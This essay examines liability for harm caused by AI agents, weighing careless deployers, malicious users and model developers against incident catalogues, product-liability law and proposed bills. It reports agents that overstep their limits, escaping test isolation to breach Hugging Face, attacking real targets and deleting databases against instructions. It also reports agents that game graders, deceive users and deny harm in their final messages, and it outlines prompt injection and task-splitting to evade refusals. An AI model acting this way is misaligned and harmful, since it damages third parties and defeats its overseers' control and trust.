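Most existing defences against the misuse of agents depend on finding somebody with bad intentions. Under criminal law, the oldest of these defences, a prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, as under the hacking statute that Ohm criticised. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people online to do things that together amount to a crime. Possibly nobody is guilty in this case, because the user didn't want a crime, the workers may not know they are taking part in one, and the law doesn't treat software as having a mind.

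Krook would fill this gap with offences that require only recklessness, or no fault at all where the risk is common knowledge. A recklessness offence would cover a deployer who saw the danger and went ahead, but not the many careless deployers who never thought about it.

Account bans have a similar limit. A company can ban someone when it sees signs of misuse, but before the PocketOS deletion, Crane was an ordinary customer with an ordinary job for his agent, so the company had no reason to ban him. Afterwards, a ban would have punished him without protecting anyone else.

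Bans don't reliably stop determined offenders either. In May 2026 Anthropic removed a platform that gave biologists covert access to its models, including the biologist whose grant application Anthropic had blocked. The operator was back within days. Google found that a group linked to China had tried to use a public script that automatically registers and cancels premium AI accounts.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stops some people. An Iranian developer building tools to spy on people in Iran made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. But Anthropic's safeguards did worse when the developer split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. The dating-app studio got almost no refusals, because no single conversation revealed the business behind the requests.

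A careless deployer usually asks for something legitimate, such as fixing a website or tidying an inbox, so the model has no reason to refuse. Training a model to stop before a destructive step might help, but it would have to recognise a risky action during an innocent task, and better detection of criminals wouldn't give it that ability.

Intent is hard to detect, even in dangerous research. In two of its biology cases, Anthropic saw toxin research that could have led to painkillers or poisons. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify which the user wants, and that it can safely offer such abilities only through programmes for vetted users. Vetting establishes who the user is, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess intent from a single request.

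### Attacks that begin with someone else's carelessness

Many of the malicious cases also involve a careless deployer. An API key is a token that lets a program use a paid service, such as an AI model. Businesses sometimes leave these keys in public code or inside a phone app, and criminals search for them constantly. Whoever finds one can run an attack at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. The activist who attacked political organisations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

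The extortionist's first attack on an AI company involved both malice and negligence. The company's automated system for evaluating software held live keys for several AI providers. The attacker fed it malicious instructions, and it disclosed the keys. The attacker intended the theft, but the company had let a system that processed material from outsiders hold credentials it probably didn't need.

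OpenClaw users faced a related problem in early 2026. Google reports that criminals distributed malicious skills, which are add-ons for the assistant. Because OpenClaw has wide access to a user's computer, a malicious skill could steal files or install more malware. OpenClaw now scans every skill in its public marketplace, which helps users who can't judge the code themselves.

Not every victim of such an attack was careless. In March 2026 a criminal group tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to different AI models, to steal credentials from those who installed it. A company that had installed LiteLLM from its normal source might have acted reasonably.

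Those who blame carelessness can reply that criminals often succeed only because somebody left a key exposed or an agent badly protected, so careless deployment is also responsible for part of the damage that threat reports attribute to malice. Defenders of the misuse view answer that an exposed key does no harm unless an attacker uses it, whereas the PocketOS deletion would have happened without any criminal.

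Both sides are right about the single incident. If the AI company had kept its live keys away from the evaluation system, this theft would have failed, and if nobody had attacked, the keys would have stayed safe. Each fault was necessary, so it makes no sense to assign the whole loss to one of them. Adding the full loss to both totals would count it twice. (Whether a careless deployer must pay when a criminal intervenes is a separate question, which negligence law has its own rules for.)

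Across many incidents, removing one of the two faults prevents less harm than it seems to, because another criminal may find the same exposed key after the police arrest the first, and a criminal can look for a different company's key if one company protects its own. But a company can move a key out of public code in minutes, which protects it from every attacker who might have found it there, while an arrest can take years and a banned user can be back within days. Even if the attacker deserves most of the blame, changing what the deployer does may still be the easiest way to prevent the next loss.

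## The case that the fault lies with models and their developers

Some agents cause harm by violating a sensible instruction. No criminal is involved in such cases, and it can seem unfair to treat the deployer as the main cause.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

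Heyneman was arguably careless not to make the agent ask before it promised money. Carelessness is a weaker explanation in Jason Lemkin's case. Wang and colleagues note that he had told Replit's agent many times to change nothing without permission, yet it deleted his database.

Another argument for blaming developers is that they are better able to fix the problem. A deployer can restrict an agent or switch to another one, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, and the improvement then reaches every customer, including those who don't know to use a test database. Anthropic built a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the exercise predicts real behaviour, and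 30% is still a lot, but customers could not have achieved that reduction by retraining the model themselves.

Developers can also test for known mistakes cheaply. Wang and colleagues report that rerunning their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

### METR's catalogue of disobedient agents

The most direct evidence of disobedience comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study.

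Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Another 24 come from public documents that METR had an AI agent search. Participating companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

METR scored each of the 44 incidents for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That finding is less reassuring for someone running an agent on a laptop, who probably won't read its logs, than for a company with a security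 team that can do the monitoring.

The catalogue can't show how often agents disobey. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, so a company that discloses more will look worse. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or never reported. And nobody counted the tasks that agents completed obediently, so a rate can't be calculated.

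In most of the accidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent missed a hazard, whereas the agents in METR's catalogue knew they were exceeding their task. The warnings that helped the first group may be less effective for an agent that already knows it is going too far.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve an answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, for many tasks, apart from one another. The agents got online, set up an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems.

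Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack. Before the attack, the agents had found a way to produce answers without doing the exercises. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They gained nothing from the attack because the grader OpenAI was using never checked how an agent had found its answer.

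Much of this supports blaming the model and its training. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of it. A customer who used such a model would have had no part in the mistake of rewarding cheating.

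But OpenAI was also the deployer, and it missed several precautions. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its customers and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also set tasks that may have had no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

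OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, and they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The company didn't discover the break-in until about a week after it happened.

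These warnings weaken any plea of ignorance, although a court would have to decide how far to combine what different teams knew. OpenAI attributes the agents' escape to software flaws that were unknown at the time, which is a better excuse for the failed isolation than for the missing monitors. Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published its prompt, so outsiders can't judge how clearly the company told the agents where to stop. The Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

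### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. Its staff asked agents built on seven models to find protected data in a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in ten of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

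In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on a person being alert.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access open and had the usual filters against hacking turned off, which was normal in such tests. Its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the agents as they worked. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration is only part of the explanation.

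In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. If these results carry over to ordinary work, telling an agent about a danger won't always be enough, and the developer will have to change the model.

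Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents from its own testing, all in exercises built by one outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, downloaded the real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first described three of these four incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four, but also that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail".

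### When experts are the careless deployers

The mistakes in these tests resemble those of ordinary deployers. The people running them allowed more access than the task needed, or failed to check that access was closed, and nobody watched closely enough to stop the agent in time. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 incident reports and found that in 20 of them the agent's environment had let the unauthorised action succeed. This supports the view that careless deployment causes much of the harm.

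These incidents also make it hard to blame non-experts in particular. OpenAI and AISI employ people whose job is to anticipate dangerous behaviour by AI models, so a safety course for small businesses would not have prevented any of the incidents.

Still, the tests say little about whether experts and amateurs are equally careless in everyday use. The experts had removed safeguards on purpose and told their agents to hack something, which a shop owner tidying an inbox doesn't do. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way unless someone has instructed them to carry out a cyberattack. (Laboratory tests also make up a noticeable share of the published incidents, which affects any count of them.)

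Bouke's model helps separate the developer's share from the deployer's. It treats an agent's work as a series of attempts, each of which may end in success, a safe stop or an unauthorised effect. The chance of an unauthorised effect on each attempt is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden, multiplied by the chance that its environment lets it succeed. Bouke assigns the first mostly to the developer, through training, and the second mostly to whoever runs the environment, through isolation and permissions.

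Suppose an agent has an impossible task. On each attempt, it has a 2% chance of trying a forbidden action, and half of those actions succeed, so the chance of harm is 1% per attempt. It also has a 1% chance per attempt of giving up safely. If nobody limits the number of attempts, it has an even chance of doing harm before it gives up. Halving either the rate of forbidden actions or the share that succeed reduces that chance to a third, and halving both reduces it to a fifth. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the developer and the deployer can be equally able to reduce the same risk.

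The agent's ability to stop matters even more. If the agent in this example never gave up, it would eventually do harm, and halving either factor would only delay the harm. Bouke also attributes this ability mostly to the developer, although a deployer can limit the number of attempts or block the forbidden route.

Like the developer, a skilled deployer can improve how a model behaves, and can do so without retraining it. Bouke cites a test in which an option to abort the task reduced cheating from 54% to 9%, and anyone who writes instructions for an agent could offer that option. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Most non-experts, however, depend on the developer to supply a good set-up.

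Better set-ups may also become less effective as models improve. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

If the developer is at fault, the obvious legal tool is product liability, the part of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law published in 1998, distinguishes three kinds of defect.

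A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care. This rule is hard to apply to AI models, because customers usually share the same model and a bad decision rarely comes from a fault in one copy. A victim may also be unable to say what went wrong inside the model. The malfunction doctrine, which the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan has discussed in relation to AI, can help by letting a court infer a defect from the failure.

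A design defect affects every unit of a product. The victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Replit's agent is a good candidate for such a claim, since keeping the development database separate from the live one was already standard practice. Replit made that separation automatic after Lemkin's loss, but American courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof that the earlier design was defective. For the same reason, someone harmed by an older model can't rely on a safer successor alone and would have to show that the developer could have made the older model safer at the time.

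A product has a warning defect if its manufacturer failed to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Anthropic's system-card warning about Opus 4.6 helps it defend against a claim by a professional software company, which might be expected to read system cards. The warning would help less against a claim by a florist who used the same model through another company's app and had never heard of system cards.

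American courts disagree about whether software is a product. They also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss, such as the working time PocketOS's customers spent rebuilding their bookings. Many agent accidents have so far destroyed data or wasted time without injuring anyone, so product liability may offer their victims little.

Yao suggests sorting cases by how the person and the agent worked together. If the person controlled each step, the agent was a tool and the usual rules on defects and warnings apply. If the agent departed from any plan that the person could reasonably be said to have endorsed, Yao would look to strict product liability, which makes the developer liable however careful it was. Cases like Heyneman's, in which the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, fall between these two. Yao compares them to hiring an independent contractor,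 where the legal test is who controlled the work. The agent's log would be the main evidence of when the agent left the authorised task.

Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself. The law covers both deployers and developers, but it doesn't decide how they should divide liability.

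### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

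Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could matter a great deal for agents, because the developer usually holds the logs and test results that a victim needs.

Under the directive, if a defective agent and a careless deployer together injure a stranger, the stranger can claim the full amount from the developer. If the victim was the careless party, a court can reduce or refuse the award. A developer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that will be hard if its own system card described the problem.

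However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Someone whose agent erases the family photographs could have a claim, but a company like PocketOS or a professor who lost his lecture notes could not. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the tools hobbyists use.

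It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face case well, because the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market, and the victim was a company.

A deployer can become a manufacturer under the directive by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

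Someone who connects an email agent to a mailbox would therefore not become its manufacturer, because the agent is meant to be used that way. A firm that removed a coding agent's confirmation step and sold the agent as a controller for heating systems would probably count as a manufacturer. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

Someone who gives an agent a combative personality file, as the operator in the matplotlib case apparently did, is harder to classify. The file may have changed the risk, but the product let users write personality files, and its developers could have foreseen that some would be bad. A hobbyist who alters an agent for private use probably isn't a manufacturer in any case, because the rule targets commercial activity.

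That leaves many careless deployers to member states' national laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, including those against deployers, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation after the recent agent incidents.

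### The American dispute over who should pay

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, want to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability law. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

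In October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The task force didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

Andrew Ferguson at the Federal Trade Commission puts more of the responsibility on whoever uses the tool than Bessent does. Their positions are hard to reconcile but don't directly contradict each other, because Bessent was talking about safety and Ferguson mainly about deception and how people talk about runaway machines. Their statements would give a court little guidance on how to divide a loss between a careless deployer and the developer of a reckless model.

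Existing law may not provide much either. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

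Several members of Congress want to fill those gaps by holding developers liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would do so if developers failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further by making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and, according to Stanciuc, by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

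According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer and has not become law. Its liability clause seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face closely, because the agents harmed an outsider and OpenAI hadn't intended it. The clause probably wouldn't help Lemkin, because he was the agent's user, not a third party.

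All three would give developers a stronger reason to fix reckless models. But if the developer always paid for harm to outsiders, a deployer would have less reason to move a powerful token or set a spending limit, unless the developer could recover some of the money from that deployer. Making deployers pay for everything would put the cost of a model's faults on the people least able to judge it, and the companies able to retrain it would have less reason to do so.

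## What the incident records show

How much these liability rules would help depends partly on who causes the harm. Several groups have now collected enough incidents to count, but their totals appear to conflict. Accidents outnumber attacks by six to one in one catalogue of agent incidents, while attacks are slightly ahead in another. Neither can be used to compare careless deployers with malicious ones, because neither records whether a deployer took reasonable care.

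### Accidents and attacks in the agent catalogues

The six-to-one ratio comes from ROGUE-AI, the project in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline. AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Other agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's account of what went wrong. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 more after correcting a detail such as a date or an amount. Two contradicted their sources. One was a headline about an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

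Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for the main pool. To qualify, an incident had to result from an action the agent chose. Wang and colleagues left out faults in a vendor's own infrastructure and every incident in which the agent's owner was malicious. The 199 consist of 89 attacks researchers demonstrated on real products, 72 incidents that did harm outside a test, 28 incidents from AI companies' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns against agents. Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker.

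Leaving out malicious owners makes sense in a study of agents' mistakes, because an agent that does what a criminal wants hasn't made a mistake. As a result, the attackers in the other ten incidents are all outsiders who hijacked or tricked somebody else's agent. ROGUE-AI excludes criminals who ran their own agents, like those in Anthropic's threat reports, so it can't show whether careless deployers do more harm than malicious ones.

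Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. At an annual rate, incidents without an attacker grew about sevenfold and those with one grew by about 40%. These figures don't show whether agents became more accident-prone, because the number of agents in use may also have grown sevenfold. Some of the growth may also come from AI companies disclosing more of their own failures. Thirty of the 199 incidents happened in companies' test environments, and none of those 30 had an attacker's instructions or a malicious component as its main cause, so they may account for up to a third of the 90 incidents without an attacker.

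Language models assigned most of the labels, but this probably doesn't change the main result. Another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, and its labels matched them in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if the first labels missed an attacker in all six other cases, 56 of the 72 incidents would still be accidents.

The older and broader catalogue, in which attacks are more common, is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). It describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The curators searched 17 kinds of source, from incident databases to court records, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record had to have a source that they could open and a quotation from it that establishes the event. They excluded 52 leads that had no such source.

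The registry counts harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a researcher who breaks into a live product has normally only demonstrated a weakness. By this definition, 184 of the 487 records involved realized harm. The 487 include cases in which a person acted on an AI system's advice, and 44 records of physical machines that don't run on generative AI. Kumar and colleagues' main group is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 of which involved realized harm.

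They break down the 81 realized harms by how each event came to light and how independently the agent was working. Adding up their figures across the levels of independence gives 44 harms from attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 34 from failures with no adversary, and three from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

The two catalogues contradict each other less than they seem to. The registry goes back to 2022, whereas ROGUE-AI starts in 2025 and most of its accidents date from 2026. The registry also doesn't exclude malicious owners, and it lists misuse as one of its triggers. Its 44 attacks may therefore include both criminals who ran their own agents and outsiders who hijacked someone else's. The published breakdown doesn't separate the two, so the registry can't be used to compare careless and malicious deployers either.

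The registry's counting rule also skews the count towards accidents, because an attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets would count once, and so would an agent that wiped one person's folder. If the registry counted victims, the share of attacks might be much higher.

The share of records that involve realized harm depends heavily on who publishes the incidents. One security research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without that site, the share rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%.

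Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The company therefore has a reason to make agents look dangerous, but no obvious reason to make accidents look more common than attacks. One curator chose the labels and a second person checked them after seeing those choices, so nobody has measured how often two people labeling independently would agree. Readers can check individual records on Enkrypt AI's public website, the *Agent Incident Registry*, which links each record to its source.

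Another vendor's count is less useful. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data-security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which an AI system did damage with no attacker, but its three categories add up to 218, and its text and chart give different numbers of deletions.

### What programmers complain about

Bug reports come from people who use the tools, so they don't depend on a journalist taking an interest. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 issues about AI coding tools and models filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They confirmed 547 safety failures, all during ordinary work with no malicious request.

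The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 221 of the 547 cases (about 40%), which supports the view that models are to blame. In ROGUE-AI, however, disobedience was the main cause of only 7 of the 72 harmful incidents (about 10%).

The gap arises partly because Al Hasan and Biswas let one incident carry several labels, whereas ROGUE-AI assigns each incident a single cause. It probably also matters who writes the reports. Someone complaining to a tool's maker has good reason to mention an instruction the tool ignored, but little reason to mention that they had no backup. The reports often leave out what the user had typed, so the researchers couldn't check these accounts. They also removed complaints that turned out to be set-up errors, which would have included many of the deployers' own mistakes.

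### Intent in the records of AI in general

People often support claims about agents with statistics about AI as a whole. Most of these statistics come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that goes back to well before language-model agents existed.

Hoffmann (2025) took a random sample of 200 incidents from it for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She linked 89 to AI failure, meaning an error, a malfunction or bias. She could not tell whether another 48 were misuse, in which someone uses an ordinary system for a harmful purpose, or harm by design, in which the developer built the system to do harm, like an app for making fake nude images. Somebody intended the harm in either case, but it is unclear whether that was the user or the developer. Overall, she concludes that most incidents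 were unintentional.

MIT's tracker draws on the same database and classes about half of its incidents as intentional. Its largest risk category is malicious actors, and the great majority of incidents in that category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A language model classifies the incidents, and MIT reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT still advises treating the patterns as indicative.

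The two results probably differ partly because of how Hoffmann classified unclear cases. Outsiders can rarely see what a company knew when it deployed a system, so she presumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. This is fair to a company that nobody has questioned, but it raises the unintentional total. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, which a two-way split hides.

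We can't learn much about agents from either result. Many of the incidents in MIT's tracker involve deepfakes, and Hoffmann's examples include scheduling software that gave Starbucks workers unpredictable hours. The software did this without anyone hacking or misusing it, and it didn't delete anything.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify incidents that involved agents. (This is not the Wang who led ROGUE-AI.) They searched the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, and kept 695 incidents. They defined agents broadly, and in 453 of these incidents a person was involved at every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. The other 242 are closer to what people now mean by an agent, but even these include a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016.

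They also found that the two collections overlap very little. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. Each collection evidently lacked many incidents that the other included, and some incidents are surely missing from both.

| Source | What it counts | Main result | Limit when comparing careless and malicious deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ROGUE-AI) | 199 eligible agent incidents, January 2025 to October 2026 | 72 did harm outside tests, 62 of them without an attacker | Leaves out malicious owners |
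| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, 2022 to September 2026 | Among generative systems that acted, 44 realized harms from attacks and 34 from failures with no adversary | Mixes malicious owners with outside attackers, and counts a whole campaign once |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures from complaints about coding tools | 221 involved a broken instruction | Covers only ordinary use and leaves out set-up errors |
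| METR | 44 incidents of deliberate disobedience by agents | 25 involved both overreach and deception | Covers only agents that acted against their users |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 incidents from two general collections, 2016 to 2026 | 242 involved a system that took the lead | Doesn't sort incidents by the deployer's intent |
| Hoffmann | Random sample of 200 AI incidents | 89 linked to AI failure, 48 either misuse or harm by design | Covers all AI and presumes that unclear cases were unintentional |
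| MIT | The whole AI Incident Database | About half intentional | Covers all AI, with many deepfakes |

The same well-known incidents appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The Replit deletion, for example, is in ROGUE-AI, the registry and both collections that Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched.

### Looking for carelessness in the labels

ROGUE-AI's closest record of carelessness is its set of labels for why each agent's action did harm. Two of these labels cover 44 of the 72 harmful incidents, or 61%. "Wrong target" (23 incidents) means the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. "Unchecked authority" (21 incidents) means it took a high-impact step without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require.

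Unchecked authority is the better sign of carelessness. A company that wouldn't let a new employee send $50,000 without a second signature has no obvious excuse for letting an agent do it. The definition already depends on what a sensible organisation would have done, which is close to the test courts use for negligence.

But the label doesn't show who should have supplied the missing check, which was also hard to determine at PocketOS. The label applies only when no other cause fits, so the count of 21 probably leaves out many incidents in which a check was missing and something else also went wrong.

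The label "wrong target" is harder to interpret. Suppose a deployer gives the test database and the live one nearly identical names, keeps the password for both in one file, and asks an agent to clear the test data. The agent clears the live data instead. Under ROGUE-AI's rules, the label is based on the cause closest to the agent's decision, so this incident would be labelled "wrong target", which leaves out the deployer's part. The label would be the same if the deployer had properly separated the two databases and their passwords and the agent had misread a clear instruction.

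Carelessness could therefore account for 21 of the 72 incidents (29%), counting only those involving unchecked authority, or 62 (86%), counting every accident as somebody's carelessness. The range can't be narrowed using the labels, and even the lower figure may be too high if many of the missing checks were the product maker's job.

Going back to the original reports wouldn't help much, because the sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't describe what controls were in place. Kumar and colleagues list the agent's access to tools as unknown for all 487. For most published incidents, outsiders know much less than they do about Crane's token.

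### How many of the deployers were non-experts

No dataset records whether the deployer had any training. ROGUE-AI records the setting in which each agent worked, but it gives totals only for the full set of 199 eligible incidents, not for the 72 that did harm outside tests. Coding accounts for 67 of the 199 and AI companies' own evaluations for 30, so about half come from settings where one would expect professionals. Add-on tools for agents account for 28 and business agents for 17.

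Of the 199 incidents, 42 happened in the settings that sound most like ordinary consumer use: browsers (17), personal assistants (15), and payments and trading (10). In 25 of the 42, the agent followed instructions planted in a web page, an email or similar material, and most incidents of that kind in ROGUE-AI are researchers' demonstrations. The other 17 did not involve planted instructions.

The incident totals don't show that non-experts cause few accidents. At least 19 of the 23 harmful "wrong target" incidents involved coding agents, which let people without training build software, and the totals don't separate engineers from users like Lemkin, an investor building an app for fun. People who use personal assistants may also be experts. Yue, who lost her emails to one, works on AI safety.

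Non-experts are also less likely to appear in the records, because they may never find out what happened. In ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of those the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message. Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 harmful sessions. An engineer might check the database anyway, but someone who can only read the final message will probably believe it.

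The records therefore can't show whether an amateur's agent is more likely to do damage than a professional's.

### How many agents were running, and what the damage cost

Comparing the risks would also require knowing how many agents were running without incident, and none of these datasets has that number. Without it, the registry can't show, for example, whether requiring approval prevents harm. Of the 78 realized harms in the registry that came from attacks or from failures with no adversary, only two involved an agent that had to ask for approval before important steps. But if only one agent in forty worked that way, we would expect about two such harms even if approval made no difference.

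Honest deployers could cause most of the incidents only because there are so many of them, even if each one is very safe. A regulator deciding whether ordinary users need a licence would care about the risk from each user as well as the total.

The size of the losses is just as unclear. Kumar and colleagues planned to sort incidents into bands of financial loss, but too few sources gave a figure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings with the US securities regulator. It covers both developers and deployers. Listed companies have lawyers and accountants to work out what an incident cost, but the study still couldn't observe those costs. When a company's filings didn't cover an incident, the incident might have cost the company nothing, or the company might have chosen not to disclose the cost.

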